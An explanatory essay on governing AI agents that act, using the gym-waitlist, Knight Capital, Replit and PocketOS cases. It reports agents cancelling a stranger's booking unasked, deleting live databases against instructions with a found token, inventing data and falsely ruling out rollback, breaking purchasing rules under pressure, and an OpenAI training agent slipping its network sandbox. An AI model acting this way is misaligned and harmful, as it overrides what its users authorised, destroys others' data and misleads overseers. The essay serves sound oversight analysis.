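# Governing AI systems that take actions: oversight beyond fairness and explainability

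## What AI governance has checked, and what changes when a system acts

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and in-house rules that governments and organisations use to try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it took shape when AI systems mostly produced a score, a label or text, and a person decided what to do with it. An AI agent instead pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps in other software. Some of those steps are actions, meaning that they change something outside the AI system, such as a payment, a booking, a deletion or a sent message. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported a small case of an agent's action going wrong, involving a place in a gym class.

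The user, whom the ABC called Andrew, ran Anthropic's model Claude through OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to other software. He asked the agent to book a popular class. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had already cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, as a test, and that Andrew was now third. He told it to undo the cancellation, but it could not.

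The reason lies in the gym's API, the interface through which other programs use its booking system. The API refused a request to make a reservation or join a waiting list unless it came from the account of the person concerned, but it did not check this for cancellations. The agent could therefore take a stranger off the list but could not put them back, and the stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the queue.

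The evidence for all this is thinner than the amount of coverage suggests, because it comes from one ABC story and the messages in it. The next day the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, published a notice (ASD, 2026) that relayed the ABC's account and added no findings. The booking company would not discuss the matter. Some readers who commented on *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, distrusted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. Accounts also differ on the order of events. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent removes the stranger after Andrew asks to move up, but The Next Web, citing the ABC, puts the first cancellation before he asked for anything. The order affects how much blame Andrew deserves. The security researcher Florian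 Roth argued that Andrew had requested something the gym offered no legitimate way to do, but this argument is much weaker if the cancellation came first. Still, the story is plausible, because it requires only a missing check on who owns a record, which is an ordinary programming mistake.

The usual AI checks do not address what happened. A bias audit compares how often a system selects people from different groups, but here the agent picked one stranger because of their position in a queue. A duty to explain would have changed nothing either, since the agent did explain itself at length. It went through numerous API calls to show why it could not reverse the removal, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, but the stranger was still off the list. Even thorough documentation of Claude's training data would not have mentioned a gap in a gym's booking software.

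### Datasheets, bias audits and explanations

Those checks are part of what one can call content-focused governance, the rules and checks that cover training data, bias in outputs and the explanation of outputs. It grew quickly between about 2018 and 2023 in response to real failures.

Documentation was an early part of AI governance. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics and test results. They proposed that the makers of a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what uses suit it, and who will distribute and maintain it. The datasheet was meant to expose a bias that a model would pick up, or a mismatch between the data and the setting in which people would use the model. The paper's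 examples include three commercial gender classifiers that were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and wrong for up to 33% of darker-skinned women, and a hiring system that Amazon abandoned because it amplified the technology industry's gender bias. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) did the same for the trained model. A model card is a one- to two-page document describing the model's intended uses and giving its test results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. The combinations matter because averages can hide a failure. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which the judges reasoned that a company that hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories could not be discriminating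 against Black women. But the women hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people hired for the factories were men. A model card also lists uses that are out of scope, such as applying a model to colour photographs when it is meant only for black-and-white ones. This list comes closest to a limit on what a system may do, but it is only a warning, and nothing in the card prevents people from ignoring it.

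New York City made comparing groups a legal duty. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results and notified candidates. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* described it as one of the first laws in the world to mandate an independent audit of algorithms for bias. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the detailed method, which is essentially two arithmetic divisions.

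Suppose a screening tool passes 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 28 of 100 in another, giving selection rates of 0.40 and 0.28. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so the second group's ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. A common threshold is 0.8, from the "four-fifths rule" in the federal government's 1978 guidelines on employee selection. The tool falls short of this threshold, which the second group would have needed 32 successful applicants to reach. The city's rule requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

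The department's worked example shows that this arithmetic can reveal a disparity, but that the result can depend on a single applicant. Women in the example have a ratio of 0.979 against men, and no racial or ethnic group falls below 0.84. A figure drops under 0.8 only in the table that combines sex with race, where Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.789. That group has 17 applicants, of whom the tool selected 7, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. The rule also lets an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which would include these 17 people out of 2,571, though the auditor must then justify the omission and still publish the group's selection rate.

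Bias audits are in a weaker position now than when the city adopted them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported that a state audit of December 2025 found the city's enforcement "ineffective". In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of employment law. In December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Employers can still be liable for a neutral practice that falls harder on one group, as lawyers pointed out in Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) before the final vote, so the calculation is still useful whatever happens to the threshold.

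The remaining strand is the duty to explain decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them, such as a refusal of credit. In many such cases, people are also entitled to have a human step in. The aim was to let people contest decisions based on wrong facts or forbidden grounds, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons.

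An AI system can mention a rule in its reasoning and still break it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve language models the role of a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. The instructions required purchases above $1,000 to go to vendors with a particular environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 for the toner cartridges, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions gave the rule as a plain command, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. When the researchers added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, one model, Gemini 3 Flash, went from 100% compliance to 34%. Across all the experiments, the models broke the rule more than 6,000 times, and in 96% of those cases they mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning.

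Nearly all of those violations would have met a requirement to provide an explanation. A reviewer who reads the explanations can find the breach, but someone has to read them before the order goes out. The models only chose a vendor in a simulation that the researchers had built to put them under pressure, so the percentages don't predict how often real purchasing agents break rules.

Several writers conclude that older governance assumed AI that advises. BBB National Programs' *Agentic AI Demands a New Governance Playbook* takes this view, while keeping fairness and explainability as a foundation. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) describes a "static guardrail problem": an organisation certifies a system as responsible once, then assumes that its behaviour will stay in line. Khan and colleagues work at IBM and are arguing for their own framework. The conclusion about older governance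 is a little too sweeping, because New York's rule already covers tools whose output overrides human judgement, and the EU AI Act, which sets its rules largely by a system's purpose, requires human oversight. It is more accurate to say that a bias audit or a datasheet does not cover what a system can do to someone else's records or money.

### A refund assistant that starts to pay

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) illustrates the change with holiday planning: a generative system can draw up an itinerary, while an agent can also make the bookings. A hypothetical shop that uses an AI assistant to handle complaints shows the consequences more precisely. The company that supplies the assistant is the provider, and the shop that uses it is the deployer.

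In the first version, the assistant reads a customer's message, looks up the order and recommends a refund, typically $50. An employee reads the recommendation and presses the button to issue the refund. Content-focused checks suit this arrangement well. The shop can test whether the assistant recommends refunds equally often for different groups of customers. If it recommends them for 28 in 100 customers in one group and 40 in 100 in another, the impact ratio is again 0.70. The shop can also require a reason for each recommendation, which the employee can check against the order.

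Then the shop connects the assistant to its payment system. The assistant can now send money by making a tool call, which is an agent's request for another program to do something. The model can have the same training data, accuracy and impact ratio as before. Bias still matters, and more directly, because an unequal recommendation now becomes an unequal payment. But a mistake that used to take up half a minute of an employee's time now costs the shop $50, and the shop has new questions to answer.

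The shop has to decide whose account the assistant uses. If the assistant borrows an employee's login, the shop's records will name that employee on every refund it makes, and it can do anything else the login allows, such as changing prices. The shop also has to decide what limit applies to refunds, and whether it covers a single refund, one customer's refunds or all refunds in an hour. The assistant can pay a refund twice without any error of judgement by the model. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the assistant sends the request again. The usual protection, which somebody has to set up, is to give each refund a unique reference so that the payment system rejects a second request with the same one.

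A shut-off, often called a kill switch, halts an agent quickly. If only the provider's engineers can operate it, it is little help to a shop on a Sunday evening, when they may be unavailable. Reversibility means whether, how fast and at what cost someone can undo an action. Once a refund has reached a customer's card, for example, the shop generally has to ask for the money back. Reversibility can differ between neighbouring functions of one system, as it did at the gym. To investigate an incident, the shop also needs an action log, a record of what the agent did, with which permission and with what result. The log must be outside the agent's control, because a fault in the agent could otherwise corrupt it.

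The money at risk before anyone intervenes follows from a simple product:

exposure = wrong actions per minute × average value × minutes until halted

If the assistant issues twenty wrong $50 refunds a minute and 45 minutes pass before someone halts it, the shop has paid out 20 × 50 × 45 = $45,000. Better accuracy reduces the number of wrong refunds, and a limit on each refund reduces their size. The time before the assistant is halted depends on how soon somebody notices and whether that person can reach the shut-off. Halting it after 15 minutes instead of 45 would save $30,000 without any improvement in the model.

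An hourly cap of $3,000, by contrast, is an execution limit, which is a cap or block that software outside the model enforces at the moment an action would take effect. At $1,000 a minute, the faulty assistant reaches the cap after three minutes, and the shop loses nothing more in the remaining 42 minutes, even if everyone is asleep.

If the cap resets on the hour, however, a fault that begins at 2:30 can spend $3,000 before 3:00 and another $3,000 after it. Applying the cap to any rolling sixty minutes prevents this. A cap also blocks legitimate refunds on a busy day. And because it limits only the rate of loss, it doesn't stop a slower fault. An assistant that wastes $2,900 every hour loses $487,200 in a week. The shop therefore needs the cap, the shut-off, and someone who checks the totals.

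Some harm does not fit the formula at all. The gym agent canceled only one booking, and not especially fast, but a stranger lost their place in a class. A spending cap would not have prevented this.

### Who agreed to it, and who was watching

What went wrong at the gym was a gap between permission and authorisation. Permission is what an agent's account or credential technically allows it to do. Authorisation is what the person or firm responsible has agreed that the agent may do, and it can be much narrower. Andrew's account had permission to cancel anybody's reservation, because the API let every account do so. Andrew had authorised a booking and, on the less favourable reading, some attempt to move him up a queue. (Engineers also use "authorisation" for the software's own test of what an account may do, and the agent's messages use the word in that sense.)

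The standard way to narrow the gap is least privilege, giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. The refund assistant should be able to refund an order but not change a price. This would have only partly helped at the gym, because the excess permission came from a flaw in someone else's system that Andrew did not know about. ASD therefore advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and avoid giving them broad access. It also advised organisations that run online services to look for such vulnerabilities themselves, because it expected agents to find and exploit them quickly.

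A simpler remedy is to tell the agent what it may not do. The journalist Graham Barlow, whom The Next Web quotes, now ends every prompt by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible action without asking. This is sensible and easy to add, but the rule in the purchasing experiment was also part of the model's instructions, and the model broke it when those instructions mentioned a weak penalty or a manager who wanted to save money. A cap in the payment system applies no matter what text the model produces, which is a reason to put the important limits there.

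Responsibility for the gap is unsettled, at least in Australia. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. He said the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model or even the operator of the vulnerable system might be liable. The answer would depend largely on what the user had authorised, so a deployer has a practical reason to write its authorisations down before an agent starts work.

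Human oversight of an agent can mean two different jobs. In the first, a person approves each action. The agent stops at an approval checkpoint, and nothing takes effect until someone consents. In the second, a person supervises many actions, or many agents, and steps in when something looks wrong. The early mistakes have already taken effect by then, so protecting the shop depends on how quickly the person can halt the activity.

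The refund assistant shows why firms drift from the first job to the second. At twenty refunds a minute, a lone approver has three seconds for each. If checking an order properly takes a minute, the shop needs twenty full-time approvers and gains little over the first version. If it keeps one approver anyway, that person will probably end up rubber-stamping, which means approving an agent's proposals without examining them, and the approvals recorded in the log will protect nobody.

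Khan and colleagues propose a middle course in which only high-impact actions go to a person. Their hospital agent can look up records only for patients assigned to the clinician who asks, cannot alter those records, and must pass any proposed change of treatment to a clinician. But it is hard to list the high-impact actions beforehand. Andrew's agent cancelled a stranger's reservation without asking anyone. It stopped for consent once that evening, when he asked it to report the flaw to the booking company and it waited for him to approve its draft email before sending it.

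Software acted on the world long before language models did. Standing orders pay rent, thermostats light boilers, and in 2012 automated orders without a working stop did serious damage to the trading firm Knight Capital. Agents differ in their generality and reach. A standing order can do only what its programmer decided in advance, so it may pay the wrong sum but can't find a way to cancel a neighbour's payment. An agent receives a goal and picks its own steps, so nobody lists in advance everything it might do. The same assistant can answer letters, issue refunds and delete records if it has the credentials. A reviewer can read a fixed program's code to find out what it might do. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is an inventory of every account, credential and interface it can reach. In Andrew's case, that inventory would have had to include a cancellation function that the gym software's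 developers had left unguarded.

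## Knight Capital, 2012: trading software without a working stop

Knight Capital's order router was a fixed program, so someone at the firm could have found the fault in time by reading its code. Nobody did, and on 1 August 2012 the router traded hundreds of millions of shares that no customer had ordered, which cost the firm more than $460 million. Although the router was not an AI system, it acted faster than people could follow, and the law already required limits on what such software could do. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described what happened in its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

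Knight was a broker-dealer, a firm that trades shares for customers and for itself. It handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, received a customer's order (the "parent" order) and sent it to exchanges and other trading venues as one or more smaller "child" orders.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for retail investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code for it. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. It reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop when an order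 was filled.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. The firm had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work.

From about 8:01 that morning, orders from some customers for pre-market trading caused an internal system to send a group of staff emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. They could have warned Knight of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

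After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Over 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders while processing 212 small customer orders. This led to more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 397 million shares of 154 companies. That is nearly 1,500 trades a second and about 1.9 million shares for each customer order. Some summaries, such as the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, give 4 million as the number of orders, but the SEC's order gives that figure for trades.

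Knight now held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Its trades also changed the prices that other investors paid or received. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

### Why staff could not stop it sooner

Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. Trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order went into an internal account called the 33 Account. This account had a $2 million limit, but no software blocked orders when the account exceeded it.

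Staff watched positions with a tool called PMON, which displayed trades only after they had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. Because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where that morning's positions were coming from.

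Knight did have automatic stops for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, which shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The router had no similar stop, and Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

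Knight should have disconnected the router first and diagnosed it afterwards. However, SMARS carried about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so an employee would have needed some confidence to switch it off without instructions.

An automatic block would have been much faster than any employee. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, and a block tied to the 33 Account's limit would have stopped the orders within the first second. The rate can't have been steady, since the failed repair increased it, but even at a tenth of the average the block would have taken effect in about eight seconds.

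### A check before each order

The law already required such a block. In *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. It covers broker-dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar system, or that give customers that access. Firms had to comply with most of it from July 2011, a year before the Knight failure.

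The rule requires controls that block an order before it reaches the market if its price or size is clearly wrong, if it appears to duplicate another order, or if it would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. A tool like PMON cannot meet this requirement because it only reports on completed trades. The firm must also control these checks itself, even when a customer's software generates the orders. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a firm may hand specific regulatory checks to a client only if that client is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account. At least once a year, the firm must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

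The rule leaves the design to the firm. One possible check would run each time the router is about to send a child order:

1. Add up the shares already traded for the parent order, the shares in its child orders still waiting at a venue, and the shares in the new child order. If the total is larger than the parent order, block the new order.
2. If the new order's price or size is outside a preset range, block it.
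3. If the router has sent more orders in the past minute than a preset maximum, block the new order.
4. Add the new order's value to the firm's current positions and its waiting orders. If the total exceeds the capital threshold, block the new order.
5. If the order has passed every test, send it and update the totals. If it failed step 1, 3 or 4, also halt the router and alert the person in charge.

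Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time. The first ten child orders pass. The eleventh would bring the total to 1,100, so step 1 blocks it and step 5 halts the router. Knight's customer would have received the right number of shares, and the firm would have had to repair a stopped router but would not have built up a multi-billion-dollar position.

Step 2 alone would not have helped much, because an unwanted order can have a normal price and size. Knight already had such a control, which kept prices within 9.5% of the best quote in the market. It didn't cover the 212 orders, because they arrived before the opening and were intended for the opening auction.

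Step 1 works only if its count comes from somewhere other than the code it is checking. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the parent orders were full, but this information never reached the router. The SEC's example of a missing control was a comparison between the orders entering the router and the orders leaving it. Steps 3 and 4 are backups in case that comparison fails too. A firm-wide capital threshold would have been far higher than the 33 Account's $2 million limit, but even a $100 million threshold would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds at the average rate. Step 4 includes waiting orders because a fast program can send many of them before the first trade appears in the firm's positions. Knight's limits for some of its trading groups did not count waiting orders.

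Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that it complied with the rule. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used leftover test data to generate price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not examine whether others could send erroneous orders. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls complied. An inventory of existing controls is a poor way to find missing ones. Making the software malfunction on purpose in a test environment, to see whether anything stops it, is more useful.

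The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of the trading loss, which had brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight merged with another trading company in July 2013. A trading loss that large gives other brokers a stronger reason to install limits than the fine does. That incentive is weaker when the harm falls mainly on someone else, such as the stranger who lost a place in the gym class.

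### Shut-offs in European trading and at OpenAI

The market access rule concentrates on stopping bad orders before they leave the firm. European Union law also requires such checks, but it is more explicit about the shut-off. Article 12 of the EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires an investment firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it is connected to, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Knight's staff lacked this information when they looked at the 33 Account.

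*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member cannot do so for technical reasons, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The venue can therefore intervene if a member loses control of its software.

Both powers apply only to unexecuted orders, so neither would have undone Knight's 4 million completed trades. Cancelling pending orders would have achieved little while the router kept sending new ones. A useful shut-off therefore has to block new actions as well as cancel pending ones.

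OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. It states that OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI does this through a central system, which it describes in *Control Room*, that is connected to every research job that runs a model. The system also stops the models' output if it breaks down. The stop takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if researchers have not built one into their own programs. The delay arises because that infrastructure stores each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay.

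Knight's router had neither a stop outside the program nor a design that halts activity when the control fails. Even with a shut-off that took 35 seconds, the router would have made about 52,000 more trades and added $86 million to its positions at Knight's average rate. A shut-off this slow therefore cannot replace a limit that can block individual orders.

The 35 seconds also begin only after someone decides to stop the job. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. A faster switch would barely have shortened that delay. OpenAI's figure also covers only its research jobs, not the agents that customers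 run. And stopping a model's output does not recall a payment that a bank has already accepted.

### Which controls suit AI agents

Execution limits outside the decision-making software carry over well, at least for payments. The hypothetical refund assistant could use almost the same procedure as the router, with the customer's original purchase in place of the parent order. The payment system would block any refund that would bring total refunds above what the customer paid. On a $50 purchase, a duplicate $50 refund would fail at step 1, whatever made the assistant send it.

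The lesson about shut-offs is mostly organisational. A deployer has to decide who may stop an agent, make clear that they can do so before anyone knows the cause, and rehearse the shutdown. Knight's failed repair is a good reason to rehearse, because engineers under pressure made a reasonable guess and spread the fault to seven more servers.

Naming a responsible firm before anything goes wrong would also help. The market access rule does this by making the broker-dealer responsible for its controls, whereas in the gym case a lawyer could only list the parties who might be liable. However, orders must pass through a licensed broker-dealer to reach an exchange, while an agent can send emails, edit files and call hundreds of online services without going through any such firm. Financial regulators can extend this model to AI agents more easily because the firms they supervise already hold licences.

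This arithmetic is harder to apply to AI agents. Every order has a price and a size, so software can add up orders of any kind and compare the total with a threshold, but a deletion or an email has no equivalent number. A deployer can cap the number of files an agent deletes in an hour, but deleting 10,000 temporary files may be harmless while deleting one customer database is a disaster. A cap on emails would not stop a single message that sends a confidential contract to the wrong person. There is also usually no equivalent of a parent order to compare the total with, because an instruction to "clear out the old files" does not specify how many files the agent should delete.

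A deployer has to limit actions such as deletions and emails by type and target instead of by amount. It can block an agent from deleting anything in a particular database or emailing anyone outside the company. These rules are cruder than a spending cap and will block some legitimate work. They also matter more, because Knight could trade out of its unwanted positions, at a cost of $460 million, but a firm cannot buy back a deleted record. A shut-off does little against a single wrong deletion, which is complete before anyone can stop it.

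## Replit, 2025: a coding agent deletes a live database

In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a company that runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr recovered its data only because a copy survived somewhere the deletion did not reach. The agent belonged to Replit, a service whose users describe the software they want in plain language and leave the agent to write and publish it. Replit markets this way of working, nicknamed "vibe coding", to people with no programming skills.

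SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, posted about the project on X as he worked, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) recounts his posts in order. On 17 July, his seventh day, he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. On 18 July he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and then found that it had deleted his database. The database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles, according to SaaStr's own account, *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*.

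Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent's messages, which Lemkin posted as screenshots, acknowledged an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. They may not all have concerned the freeze, since The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about them alongside a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

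The freeze existed only as text in a chat. Software teams normally enforce a freeze by locking the system that accepts changes, but Replit had no such lock. It also gave each app a single database for both testing and live data, though SaaStr had assumed there were two. Any destructive command the agent ran while building the app therefore went to the live records.

Most of the evidence comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's messages. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Lemkin did not publish his full prompts, and questions whether a project a few days old should be called "production". But on 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by NDTV that the agent had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this "should never be possible".

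### The recovery that the agent ruled out

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database, because it had "destroyed all database versions". On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked.

A rollback restores an app, including the contents of its database, to an earlier checkpoint, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*. Neon, which hosted Replit's databases, tracks every change to the data and typically keeps that history for up to seven days, so it can rebuild a database as it stood at any moment in that period. The agent's commands changed the current version but left the history intact.

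The agent's false answer could have done more damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it and spent a week rebuilding his records by hand, the history might have expired. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent (*AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure*, 2025). The Stack is less sympathetic, since Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback covers database changes. SaaStr attributes the false answer to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. A company should therefore write down and rehearse its recovery procedure before an incident, so that nobody has to ask the agent.

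The evidence doesn't establish the cover-up that SFist and SaaStr both describe. The agent had invented data before the deletion, but it acknowledged the deletion when Lemkin questioned it. Its statement about recovery was wrong, but a model without the relevant documentation could easily make that mistake without intending to hide anything.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and build a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. According to SaaStr, the agent would also have to consult Replit's documentation. The database separation was in beta that month, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Sawers (2025) reported on 1 October that Replit had introduced the planning mode.

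According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can no longer modify the live database directly and can read it only through a read-only copy. But if the agent changes the structure of the development database, such as by deleting a column, Replit makes the same change to the live one when the user publishes an update. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The documentation describes this protection for Replit's own databases, so a user who connects another company's database has to find out separately what the agent can do there.

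Lemkin originally asked for an enforceable freeze, which is harder to provide. On 20 July he wrote that the agent had broken a new freeze within seconds. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode solves this, because that mode restrains the agent only while somebody keeps it on.

### PocketOS, 2026: a token in the wrong file

Nine months later, a different agent deleted another company's live data, even though that company did have a separate test environment. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

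The agent was doing a routine job in the test environment when a login failed to match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. For this it needed a token, a long password that lets software act on an account, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed any other action in the Railway account. The agent deleted the volume with one request, which Crane said took nine seconds.

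The volume held both the live database and its backups. The newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

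Abdelwahab announced for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported the same. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used, but mentions that Railway keeps offsite backups for fires and hardware failures, whatever its customers' settings, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. The headline on Crane's post is therefore out of date, although the recovery came too late for Saturday's customers.

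Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment within a project, but its process for creating a token did not make these options obvious. He does not mention tokens limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, so Crane seems to be right on that point. Neither man disputes that the token involved gave access to the whole account or that its owner did not know this.

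The two incidents had different causes, which matters for anyone copying Replit's fix. Replit had connected its agent to the live database from the start. PocketOS had given its agent a task in a test environment, and the agent gained access to the live data on its own. According to its later explanation, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. But the environments were separate only in how PocketOS had arranged its systems, and the token worked in both. Separate databases protect live data only if the agent can't obtain a credential that works for both.

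### Where each control acts

Both companies had told their agents not to do what they did. Crane's project rules and Cursor's standing instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. He concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", a system prompt being the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The reason becomes clear from the order of events when an agent deletes something:

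1. The agent software gives the model its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps.
2. The model produces text, which includes a tool call such as a request to delete a volume.
3. The agent software sends the request to another system, along with a credential.
4. That system checks whether the credential allows the operation.
5. If it does, the system carries out the deletion.

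An instruction in a prompt has an effect only at step 2, where it is one of many pieces of text that influence what the model produces. No later step compares the request with the instruction. The database receives a valid credential and a command, but not the chat in which somebody wrote "DO NOT CHANGE ANYTHING".

Even a very obedient model is a weak safeguard if it works for long enough. If the chance that it ignores an instruction on any one occasion is p, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n occasions is

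1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p of a breach on each occasion is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one breach in a thousand independent occasions is about 63%. Real occasions are not independent, and p can change with the circumstances, as it did in the purchasing experiment when the instructions mentioned a weak penalty.

Permissions take effect at step 4. If the agent's database account can read records but not delete them, the database rejects a delete command, whatever the model has written. This is called least privilege, and a company can check it beforehand by logging in as the agent and trying to delete something. The result holds until somebody changes the settings. Least privilege is harder to achieve when the agent can find other credentials, as at PocketOS, because it has to cover all of them, including ones in old files that nobody meant the agent to use. Railway now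 offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens for chosen projects, but this helps little if an old token for the whole account is still on the same machine.

Some agents need to delete things. A company that uses one to tidy up its test databases can give it a credential that works only on those databases and expires when the job ends. An agent that has to change the structure of the live database is harder to restrict, because the permission it needs is close to the permission that would let it destroy data. The company then depends much more on being able to reverse a mistake.

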